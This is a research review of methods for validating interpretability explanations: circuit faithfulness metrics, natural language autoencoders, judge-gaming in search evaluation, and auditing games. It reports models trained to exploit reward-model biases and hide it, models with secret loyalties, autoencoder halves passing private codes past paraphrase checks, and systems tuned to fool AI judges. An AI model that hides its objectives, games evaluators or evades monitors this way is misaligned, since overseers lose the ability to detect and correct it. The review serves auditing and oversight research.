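*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a toy model in which a circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A is faithful because A reproduces the right output when B is set to zero. It is incomplete because removing A from both the circuit and the full model makes the circuit always output 0, while the full model still produces the right output through B. An engineer who disabled A, believing it was the whole mechanism behind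 a dangerous behaviour, would leave that behaviour unchanged.

The circuit with both A and B is complete, but it seems to contain more than it needs, since removing either one alone makes no difference. In a sensible test of minimality, a component is therefore necessary if removing it matters once some of the others are gone. Both tests involve removing subsets of components, and a circuit of 20 components has about a million subsets, so researchers can try only a sample.

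### One circuit with many scores

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports that the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. The paper used a simpler formula, dividing the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting an ablated score.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They tried ablating connections instead of whole components, replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and ablating at every word instead of only at the positions outside the circuit's description. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero. The combination closest to the discoverers' own hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions,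 had a median score well above 100 percent. Seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations.

The result also depended on whether scores were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. In a hypothetical case, the full model scores 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the scores first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 138. Miller and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for the GPT-2 circuit, and on a few sentences the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the full model's score. The original 87 percent was an average over sentences on which the circuit scored far above the full model and others on which it scored below. For someone relying on the circuit, the spread across sentences is at least as important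 as the average.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because each ablation method tests the circuit on a different task. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Replacing activations with zeros removes that information too, so a faithful circuit must also include the parts that supply it. Miller and colleagues recommend stating the method precisely. For certification, a team should also choose the method before seeing any scores, since trying several and reporting the best is another form of multiple testing.

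### Random circuits and a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues made such comparisons easier by fixing the tasks, models and replacement inputs. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1. An area of zero is best. A method does well only if its small circuits are faithful, so the measure also reflects minimality.

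The null control is a circuit of randomly ranked connections, which scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Lower scores are better, and the best methods scored far lower. EAP-IG-inputs, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, scored 0.03 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Llama 3.1 at completing a sentence with the right name. It scored 0.22 on hard science questions. A method that looks for similar vectors instead of measuring effects scored 0.83 on the name task in Llama, worse than the random circuits. Unlike the SAE scores above, this metric clearly separates good methods from random choice.

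The benchmark is much less useful for approving a particular circuit. Mueller and colleagues moved the focus from individual circuits to methods, and they describe their version of minimality as useful mainly for relative comparison. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods against it. The best AUROC for identifying the circuit's connections was 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random ranking. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly, scored only 0.28, although it had the best result of any method on GPT-2. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the low score, but good faithfulness on one model evidently does not guarantee finding the right connections on another.

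### Editing an NLA's text

Researchers can also test an NLA's text with interventions, because the second half of the NLA turns any text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's next line ended in "rabbit", and the NLA's text for the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

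To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned the original and edited texts into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, the edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were the most common endings. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

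A push towards "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning anything. The test with rewards for even numbers largely avoids this problem. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text made odd answers more common, although the edit did not tell the model to give them. The researchers made the change at a single position, the end of the tag containing the reward rule, and every answer was still a number. A random vector had less effect, so the result was not just due to disturbing the model.

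A random vector is a fairly easy control to beat, though, since it may be unlike anything the model normally computes. A harder control would be another edit to the same text, replacing "reward" with a word that should not affect the choice of number. In the rhyme experiment, the researchers could make the "mouse" edit at a point where the model has no rhyme to plan. If "mouse" then appeared just as often, the original result would be weak evidence of planning.

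Passing such a test supports only the edited claim, and the same NLA text may contain a dozen others, some of them false. A failed edit is also hard to interpret. The rhyme edit failed half the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have been spread over several words, mattered more at another layer, or been lost in the conversion from text to activation.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

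Passing a causal test is weaker evidence for an explanation if other explanations pass it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logic gates, giving about 45,500 explanations in all.

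They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. This approach uses interchange interventions, which Mueller and colleagues illustrate with addition. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, while 30 plus 47 needs no carry. If researchers copy the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer, and it can expose a poor hypothesis. In the benchmark, a leading method for locating the carry reached 65 percent in the best layer of Llama 3.1 and 35 percent in Gemma 2.

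But in the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other scored 100 percent. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To run an interchange intervention, researchers need a map from the model's activations to the variables of the proposed algorithm. If the map can be as complicated as they like, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that performs the task. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues got 100 percent accuracy for an algorithm that picks the right name in a sentence, using Pythia models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task at all, so the accuracy evidently came from the complicated map.

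One reply is to allow only simple maps. The proof does not apply to linear maps, which came close to 100 percent only once the model was fully trained. But some concepts seem to have non-linear representations, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues also point out that their proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

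A random-network control makes this dilemma less severe. In their experiments, simpler maps succeeded as training went on, so a map that works on the trained model and fails on a random one is evidence about what the model learned. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved variable localization in a competition based on the MIB benchmark. Either the models store those variables non-linearly or the maps are supplying some of the computation. Higher accuracy on the trained model is consistent with both, which is why the control matters for current methods.

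Other researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but give the same predictions. This argument works well for explanations used as leads or monitors. It is weaker when an engineer plans to disable a mechanism, because "A does it" and "B does it" predict the same behaviour until the engineer switches one of them off.

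Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle such cases either, since A and B are equally simple, but more varied interventions can. If researchers force A to 1 in the toy model, the output is always 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters, so only the circuit with both still fits. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that still fits. A safety team could then rely on whatever those explanations have in common.

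Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, so a large language model, which learns many tasks, might have fewer explanations too. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

SAE features in language models are not unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random starting weights. For one large SAE on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features recurred across runs.

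*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in several models, the features that seemed most important were less stable across training runs than other features. The researchers ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A few extremely large values put most of the variation in the activations along one direction, and each SAE had rebuilt that direction from a different set of features whose side effects cancelled out. Ablating one of these features left the side effects of the others uncancelled, which made predictions much worse, so the feature looked important.

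When the researchers removed that direction before training the SAE and added it back after, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The share for all features stayed between 44 and 68 percent. A team that wants to rely on one feature can train a second SAE and check whether the feature recurs.

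## Scores that improve while the explanation does not

Training a second SAE shows whether a feature was an accident of one run. It doesn't help when training rewards the same score that a team later uses for certification, because every run is then pushed to raise that score, whether or not the explanation improves. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency for a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. It can happen without anyone cheating, although a model trying to mislead its auditors could also exploit the gap between the score and the quality of the explanation.

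### Search systems tuned to their judge

In 2024 TREC ran a task for systems that find documents and write an answer from them. Human assessors and an AI judge, UMBRELA, both judged the documents. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues used UMBRELA to reorder the submitted systems' results, then scored the new lists with both sets of judgments. They used NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. The reordering did improve the results according to the human judgments, but twelve of the reordered systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by those judgments and above 0.95 by UMBRELA's. If the pass mark had been 0.90, all twelve would have passed on UMBRELA's judgments and none on the human ones.

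The rankings became less reliable too. UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18 percent of pairs, more than twice the share before the reordering. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that measured agreement between AI and human rankings with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Tau was 0.89 for ordinary systems. Once the systems included parts of the judge, it fell to 0.63 overall and 0.38 among the top ten. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that a submission built to exploit the automatic judging ranked 5th by that method and 28th by manual assessment. Search researchers have relied on rankings staying much the same when the judge changes, but that seems to hold only for systems developed without the judge.

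Keeping the test secret is only a partial remedy, because a system can still guess some of what the test contains. *Insider Knowledge* examines this using Crucible, a system that writes reports by first listing the questions a good report should answer. An AI judge then checks each report against a hidden list of such questions, which people wrote without AI help. Crucible could get near-perfect scores when it had access to parts of the test, such as the judge's prompts or the hidden list. Even without access, it sometimes guessed a question on the list, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson. Anyone who reads the same documents is likely to think of some of the same questions.

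### How an NLA earns its score

An NLA has an even closer connection to its judge, because the judge is one half of the NLA and both halves train together.

The verbalizer, the half that writes, is a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert an activation where the copy would normally take in a word, and the copy writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, the half that turns the text back into an activation, is also a copy of the model, but it stops at the layer the activation came from.

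Untrained copies write nonsense about activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce this guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guess. The main stage of training uses no supplied descriptions. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the verbalizer's changing descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm-up.

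The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the mean activation, and E is an average over many texts. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.40 and the NLA's error is 0.12, the score is 1 − 0.12/0.40, or 0.70. An NLA typically scores about 0.3 or 0.4 after the warm-up, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

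This formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. The score is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but its texts did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information known to be in the activation.

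### Anthropic's checks

Because the two halves learn together, they could develop a code that no human reader would notice. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the verbalizer's texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score should have collapsed if it depended on hidden signals in the wording, but it dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

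The writing got steadily worse during training. The texts also made many false claims about the passage the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the reconstruction score rose.

The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, report that 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent of its claims about named entities and 24 percent of its claims about details. These figures support reading its texts for themes.

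Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time to measure each one's contribution to the reconstruction. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. This suggests that the training reward favours true claims to some extent. But the pattern was too noisy in individual texts to be much use for checking a particular claim, and evidently too weak to reduce the number of false claims.

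### A good score from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner in effect ran a null control for the reconstruction score. They trained one NLA on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way, and another using warm-up descriptions in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. When the text was an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

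| | Normal warm-up | False warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm-up | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm-up | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false warm-up nearly matched the normal NLA's reconstruction score, while 99.3 percent of its claims remained implausible. A certificate that required a reconstruction score of 0.65 would have passed both NLAs. The normal NLA's claims also became much less truthful as its score improved.

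This seems to happen partly because a few correct words account for most of the score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to lie about everything else. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of the normal descriptions, which is about that last word, and it reached 0.67. The false statements may also have been false in a consistent way that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

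Training did remove useless material. When every warm-up description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer stopped adding it within 100 steps. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without carrying any information about the activation. A false statement that varies with the activation can still help the reconstructor, so training won't necessarily remove it.

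These NLAs were trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used in its own setup, and far fewer of their claims were plausible than those of the Opus 4.6 NLA. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower reconstruction score than these NLAs, 0.61, which is further evidence that the score does not measure truthfulness.

### Changing one claim at a time

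In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in the texts of a public NLA for the same Qwen model. An AI editor replaced one claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the text alone, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the edited text. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this edit lowered the score by more than a set amount, because the reconstruction then depended on that claim.

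The score is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, rescaled so that a mismatched pair scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The unedited texts averaged 0.84. Only about 2 percent of the 1,517 specific claims were grounded, and the share stayed between 1.6 and 4.2 percent when Dingeto varied the drop in score required to count a claim as grounded.

The 2 percent is a lower bound, because the reconstructor responds weakly even to information that is certainly in the activation. In a related test, it identified a topic known to be there only 28 percent of the time. If the claim test misses grounded claims at a similar rate, the true share would be around 7 or 8 percent, which is still very low for a text with a score of 0.84.

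In other edits, the score kept 89 percent of its value when the texts were paraphrased and 85 percent when their function words were masked, but only 4 percent when their content words were masked. The reconstructor apparently uses the general subject of the text and hardly any of its details.

Most of the specific details may not have been in the activation. When Dingeto trained probes to read specific facts from single activations, their accuracy above chance was about 6 percent, compared with 18 percent for the general subject. The warm-up descriptions are full of specific examples because the Claude model that writes them can read the passage. The verbalizer learns to write in the same style but works only from the activation, so it may have to invent the details that the activation lacks.

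### Private codes

Dingeto found a different failure in toy models trained on stories with a fixed template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so the right answers are always known. In one example, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the NLA's text described her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94.

| Word in the NLA's text | Word in the story | Drop in score when the NLA's word changes |
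|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

Three of the false words mattered to the reconstruction, but the only true word hardly did. The reconstructor had learned to treat "market" and "mirror" as signals for something other than their usual meanings. The activation could not have contained "paint," because the story mentions painting only after the point where the activation was read. The two halves of the system were using that slot in the sentence to pass other information.

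Codes like these appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private to each pair, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's texts. In the parts of the text that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded, so a generally worse reconstructor does not explain the drop.

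Anthropic's paraphrasing test would probably miss this kind of code. Rewording a sentence or translating it into French preserves the meaning of "market", so a code made of false meanings rather than odd wording could survive both. Nobody has shown that large NLAs use such codes, but Dingeto saw a similar pattern outside the toy models, in Pythia-160M. Of the words that the NLA claimed were in the passage, 48 percent were grounded and only 6 percent were true.

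### More training and worse texts

Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in its Claude models, but it rose in open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. One judge scored usefulness by answering questions from the NLA's text alone, another scored support by comparing the text's claims with the original passage, and a third looked only for bad writing.

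As the reconstruction score rose, the texts became more useful but less reliable. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects correlated with variance explained at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the original passage contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. Even so, a judge given only the NLA's text could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

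A text can be both useful and false. One passage said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's text contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader of that text would correctly gather that the passage gave someone's real name, but get the name wrong.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked scores on tasks closer to auditing over 500 steps of training on Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model had to answer a maths problem with only a number, and a judge checked whether the natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) text mentioned a plausible method. In another, a judge used the NLA's texts to estimate when a piece of prose was written, between 1700 and 1920. Scores on both tasks rose quickly in the first 100 steps and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Other scores,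 including one for finding a secret word that the model had learned to hide, kept rising for most of training.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that facts about method and period may do little to help rebuild the activation, so further training replaces them with something that helps more, such as quotes from the passage. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each passage, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. That is within the range reported for Anthropic's NLAs, although on a different model. A team that knows only that an NLA scores 0.64 therefore can't tell whether its texts contain anything the team couldn't have read in the transcript.

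Rewarding truth directly created a new target. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout training. The texts made fewer false claims, apparently because they became vague. Describing a Korean language event, a standard NLA invented a student organisation at Berkeley and a club in Chicago. The NLA trained with the truth reward described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university.

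Applying the reward for only the last 50 steps worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the texts became only slightly vaguer, though less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. But Opus 4.8 also graded the accuracy of the final texts, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's grading habits, as it did for the search systems and UMBRELA. The reward also ignored any claim that the judge could not check, including claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones auditors most need to be accurate.

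Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction target instead. The standard reward depends on a single best guess at the activation, so it can fail to credit useful information. For example, if an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a text that narrows this to "east or west" doesn't improve the best single guess, because the average of those two directions is the same as the average of all four. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to remove the noise, so ruling out north and south helps. The texts were about as useful as those from the standard method, and the share of contradicted or unsupported claims fell from 78 to 84 percent to between 61 and 73 percent, which is still most of the claims.

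### Picking out an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is in the test and that better training cannot remove it. Suppose an NLA's text associates an activation with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the mention of apologetic words alone, so the claim about softening bad news, which describes what the activation does, could be false without lowering the score. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough to pick them out without knowing what the suspect did on the night in question.

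A claim about purpose can still affect the score if its wording moves the reconstruction closer to or further from the original. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say the claim then gets credit for the movement, not for being true. This fits Anthropic's deletion test, in which false claims contributed more when they were closer to the subject.

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld's argument is Anthropic's experiment in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in an NLA's text led the model to give more odd numbers. They answer that this shows a causal link between the activation and the choice, but not whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. An auditor would need to know which of these it is before reporting that a model knew it was cheating.

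They also point out that Anthropic's advice to confirm NLA readings by other methods is hardest to follow where the readings would be most valuable. The researchers could find the faulty training data behind the language switching, but nobody can directly check whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA's texts tended to mention such suspicions less often when test prompts were made more realistic, but activations that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would have produced the same result.

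Šekrst and Geld show that a high reconstruction score cannot establish a claim about purpose, but they don't show that such claims are usually wrong. The studies of false claims don't settle whether they are, because those studies covered claims about the passage, which can be checked against the passage.

### The case for the reconstruction score

Reconstruction is still useful as a training target. Every score that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved sharply in the first 100 steps, and scores on Anthropic's tests improved along with variance explained in all three Claude models. NLAs have also helped AI agents in auditing contests. Within a single training run, a very low reconstruction score is a good reason to distrust the texts, since they can't yet convey much about the activation. A rise from 0.70 to 0.75 late in training is much weaker evidence that the texts have improved.

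Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated the score as proof that a text is true, and they warned that the objective does not require it to be. Dingeto replies that NLAs still come with this score and that their users rely mainly on it.

Whether a claim recurs is a better sign of its truth than the overall score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often the claims in its final text had also appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence requires only a few more texts and is a sensible way to choose which claims to follow up. But ten readings by one verbalizer are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and a verbalizer that tends to report deception could do so ten times in a row.

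### Checks kept out of training

The simplest safeguard is to certify with a score that was not used to train the NLA or to choose which version to keep. Lek and colleagues, for example, chose the version from each run by how useful its texts were, which slightly improved their usefulness figures but not their figures for unsupported claims. A team that tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on a held-out score has started to train on that score and needs a different one for certification.

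Crucible's lucky guesses suggest that new test questions of the same kind may not be enough. The held-out score should measure something different, such as whether the text identifies the method behind an answer instead of the topic. Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of tasks, since the scores can move in opposite directions.

The evaluator should be independent too. For the reconstruction score, evaluators should train a second reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's texts and treat a large drop in the score as a sign of a private code. For AI judges, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz and colleagues) proposes having several models vote and excluding any model related to the system under test.

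Neither safeguard certifies an individual claim. To test one, an auditor can check whether it is true, where possible, and change only that claim to measure the effect on the reconstruction. If the claim is true but changing it has no effect, the verbalizer may have guessed it, and the reconstruction score adds no support. If it is false but changing it has a large effect, the verbalizer and reconstructor may be using a private code. The edits also need checking, because one AI editor that Dingeto tried changed more than the intended claim in almost a third of cases, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

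When nobody can check a claim directly, Šekrst and Geld propose listing it separately from claims that only identify the activation, and marking it as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening on the model. They would also report the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the error rate on uncheckable ones. This is a reasonable starting assumption, though they acknowledge that the two rates may be unrelated. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, it would mean assuming that at least a third of even its broad claims about the model's thinking are wrong.

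Generating more texts and keeping the best one is a poor substitute. In one of Dingeto's tests, an independent judge picked the most truthful of five texts, and the share of false claims fell only from 75 to 69 percent. When claims in the toy stories were checked against separate probes, every claim the probes flagged was false, but they caught only 27 of 733 false claims about things the activation could have held, because most of that content was too faint to read.

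Dingeto's solution, RECAP, changes the model under study. While the model trains, small classifiers predict chosen facts about the text from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. In the toy stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, 44 percent of the words the NLA named were correct, compared with 6 percent without RECAP, and a probe could tell true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96 instead of 0.82. The method covers only facts that someone chose in advance. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the classifiers, most of the benefit was gone within 250 steps, so a developer would have to keep them running and test the model again after each round of training.

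## Measuring whether an explanation helps its reader

An explanation can be true but useless if its reader could have worked out the same thing without it. The direct measure of usefulness is uplift, the difference in the same reader's performance on the same task with and without the explanation. If an engineer finds the cause of 50 out of 100 faults from transcripts alone, and 58 when also given explanations, the uplift is 8 percentage points. Reporting only the 58 would credit the explanations for faults the engineer could have diagnosed from the transcripts alone.

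It is hard to compare how the same person handles a case with and without an explanation, because they remember the case the second time. Researchers therefore have to divide the cases or the readers at random. An AI agent can do a task twice with no memory of the first attempt, which makes AI readers convenient for these tests. Small improvements still take many cases to detect. A team would need about 1,100 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 percent, but only about 110 for a rise from 3 to 13 percent.

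### Better search engines, but no better searchers

Voorhees could point to methods that did best in laboratory tests and later improved working search engines. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues tested directly whether better laboratory scores help users, by giving people a task and a search system with a better or worse score. The systems with better scores did not make their users more successful. One likely reason is that a searcher who gets a poor list can read further down it or rephrase the query. Readers of explanations can compensate in a similar way. For example, an auditor with a vague description of a feature can look at the texts that make it fire.

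The size of an uplift also depends on what the reader had before. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) reviewed published gains in retrieval and found that they rested on weak baselines. A field can publish such gains for years without its best systems improving. For example, researchers whose new method raises a score from 0.20 to 0.24 can report a 20 percent gain even if an older system already scores 0.28.

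### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then score an investigator on finding it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how much each tool helps. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with four teams who knew nothing about the model's objective or training. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, attacks designed to provoke the behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

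The model in that game shapes its answers to score well with reward models, which grade answers during training. Its training data included invented documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They ranged from harmless ones, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, like an aversion to recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

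Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of this model built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its tools varied from run to run. The agent won only if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, so listing the habits was not enough. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

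That is a clear improvement on a baseline close to zero, but the agent still fails in at least 85 percent of its runs. A team could repeat the audit, since ten independent runs with a 13 percent success rate would include at least one success about three times in four. But somebody would then have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

In the experiment's other conditions, the uplift depended on what data the agent could search. When it could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it often typed in "reward model" and found them almost immediately. The NLA gave no benefit in that condition and was nearly a distraction. When the agent could search all the training data, it did worse than with the pretraining data alone because it mostly looked in the later stages of training, and the NLA did help. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. NLAs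 mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already noticed with the idea of reward-model bias, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits it found.

Two choices in the set-up probably favoured the NLA. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. The researchers also found that their grading rules gave too little credit to reports with evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to make that evidence count. The clause seems fair, and they checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, but an agent with an NLA is much more likely to have such evidence.

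Repeated audits of one model also give a sample of only one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Direct questions don't reveal the hidden behaviour in any of them. An investigator agent searched for the behaviours with different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under audit. So an interpretability tool that helps an auditor with no such prompt generator may be improving on a weak baseline.

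The difficulty of an audit also depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and better training against confession made auditing harder still. The reward-pleasing model learned about its biases from synthetic documents, so it may have been one of the easier models to audit, although it also had later training.

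### Behaviours that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, measured uplift on behaviours that models had picked up by themselves. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that included a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so with "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave 9 as the top of the range, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

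The researchers found thousands of such cases with an automatic pipeline called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It defines the behaviour with a yes-or-no question, which then stays fixed. The investigator runs 10 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every response. Finally, an AI judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the pipeline discards weakly supported cases. Each investigation costs about $2.

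Karvonen and colleagues judge claims only by the measured results of the edits, not by the written explanations, which often look convincing. From each investigation they take up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. Discarding anything in between keeps most claims clear of the 30-point line, which matters because the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because each involves a cause that the investigator thought worth testing.

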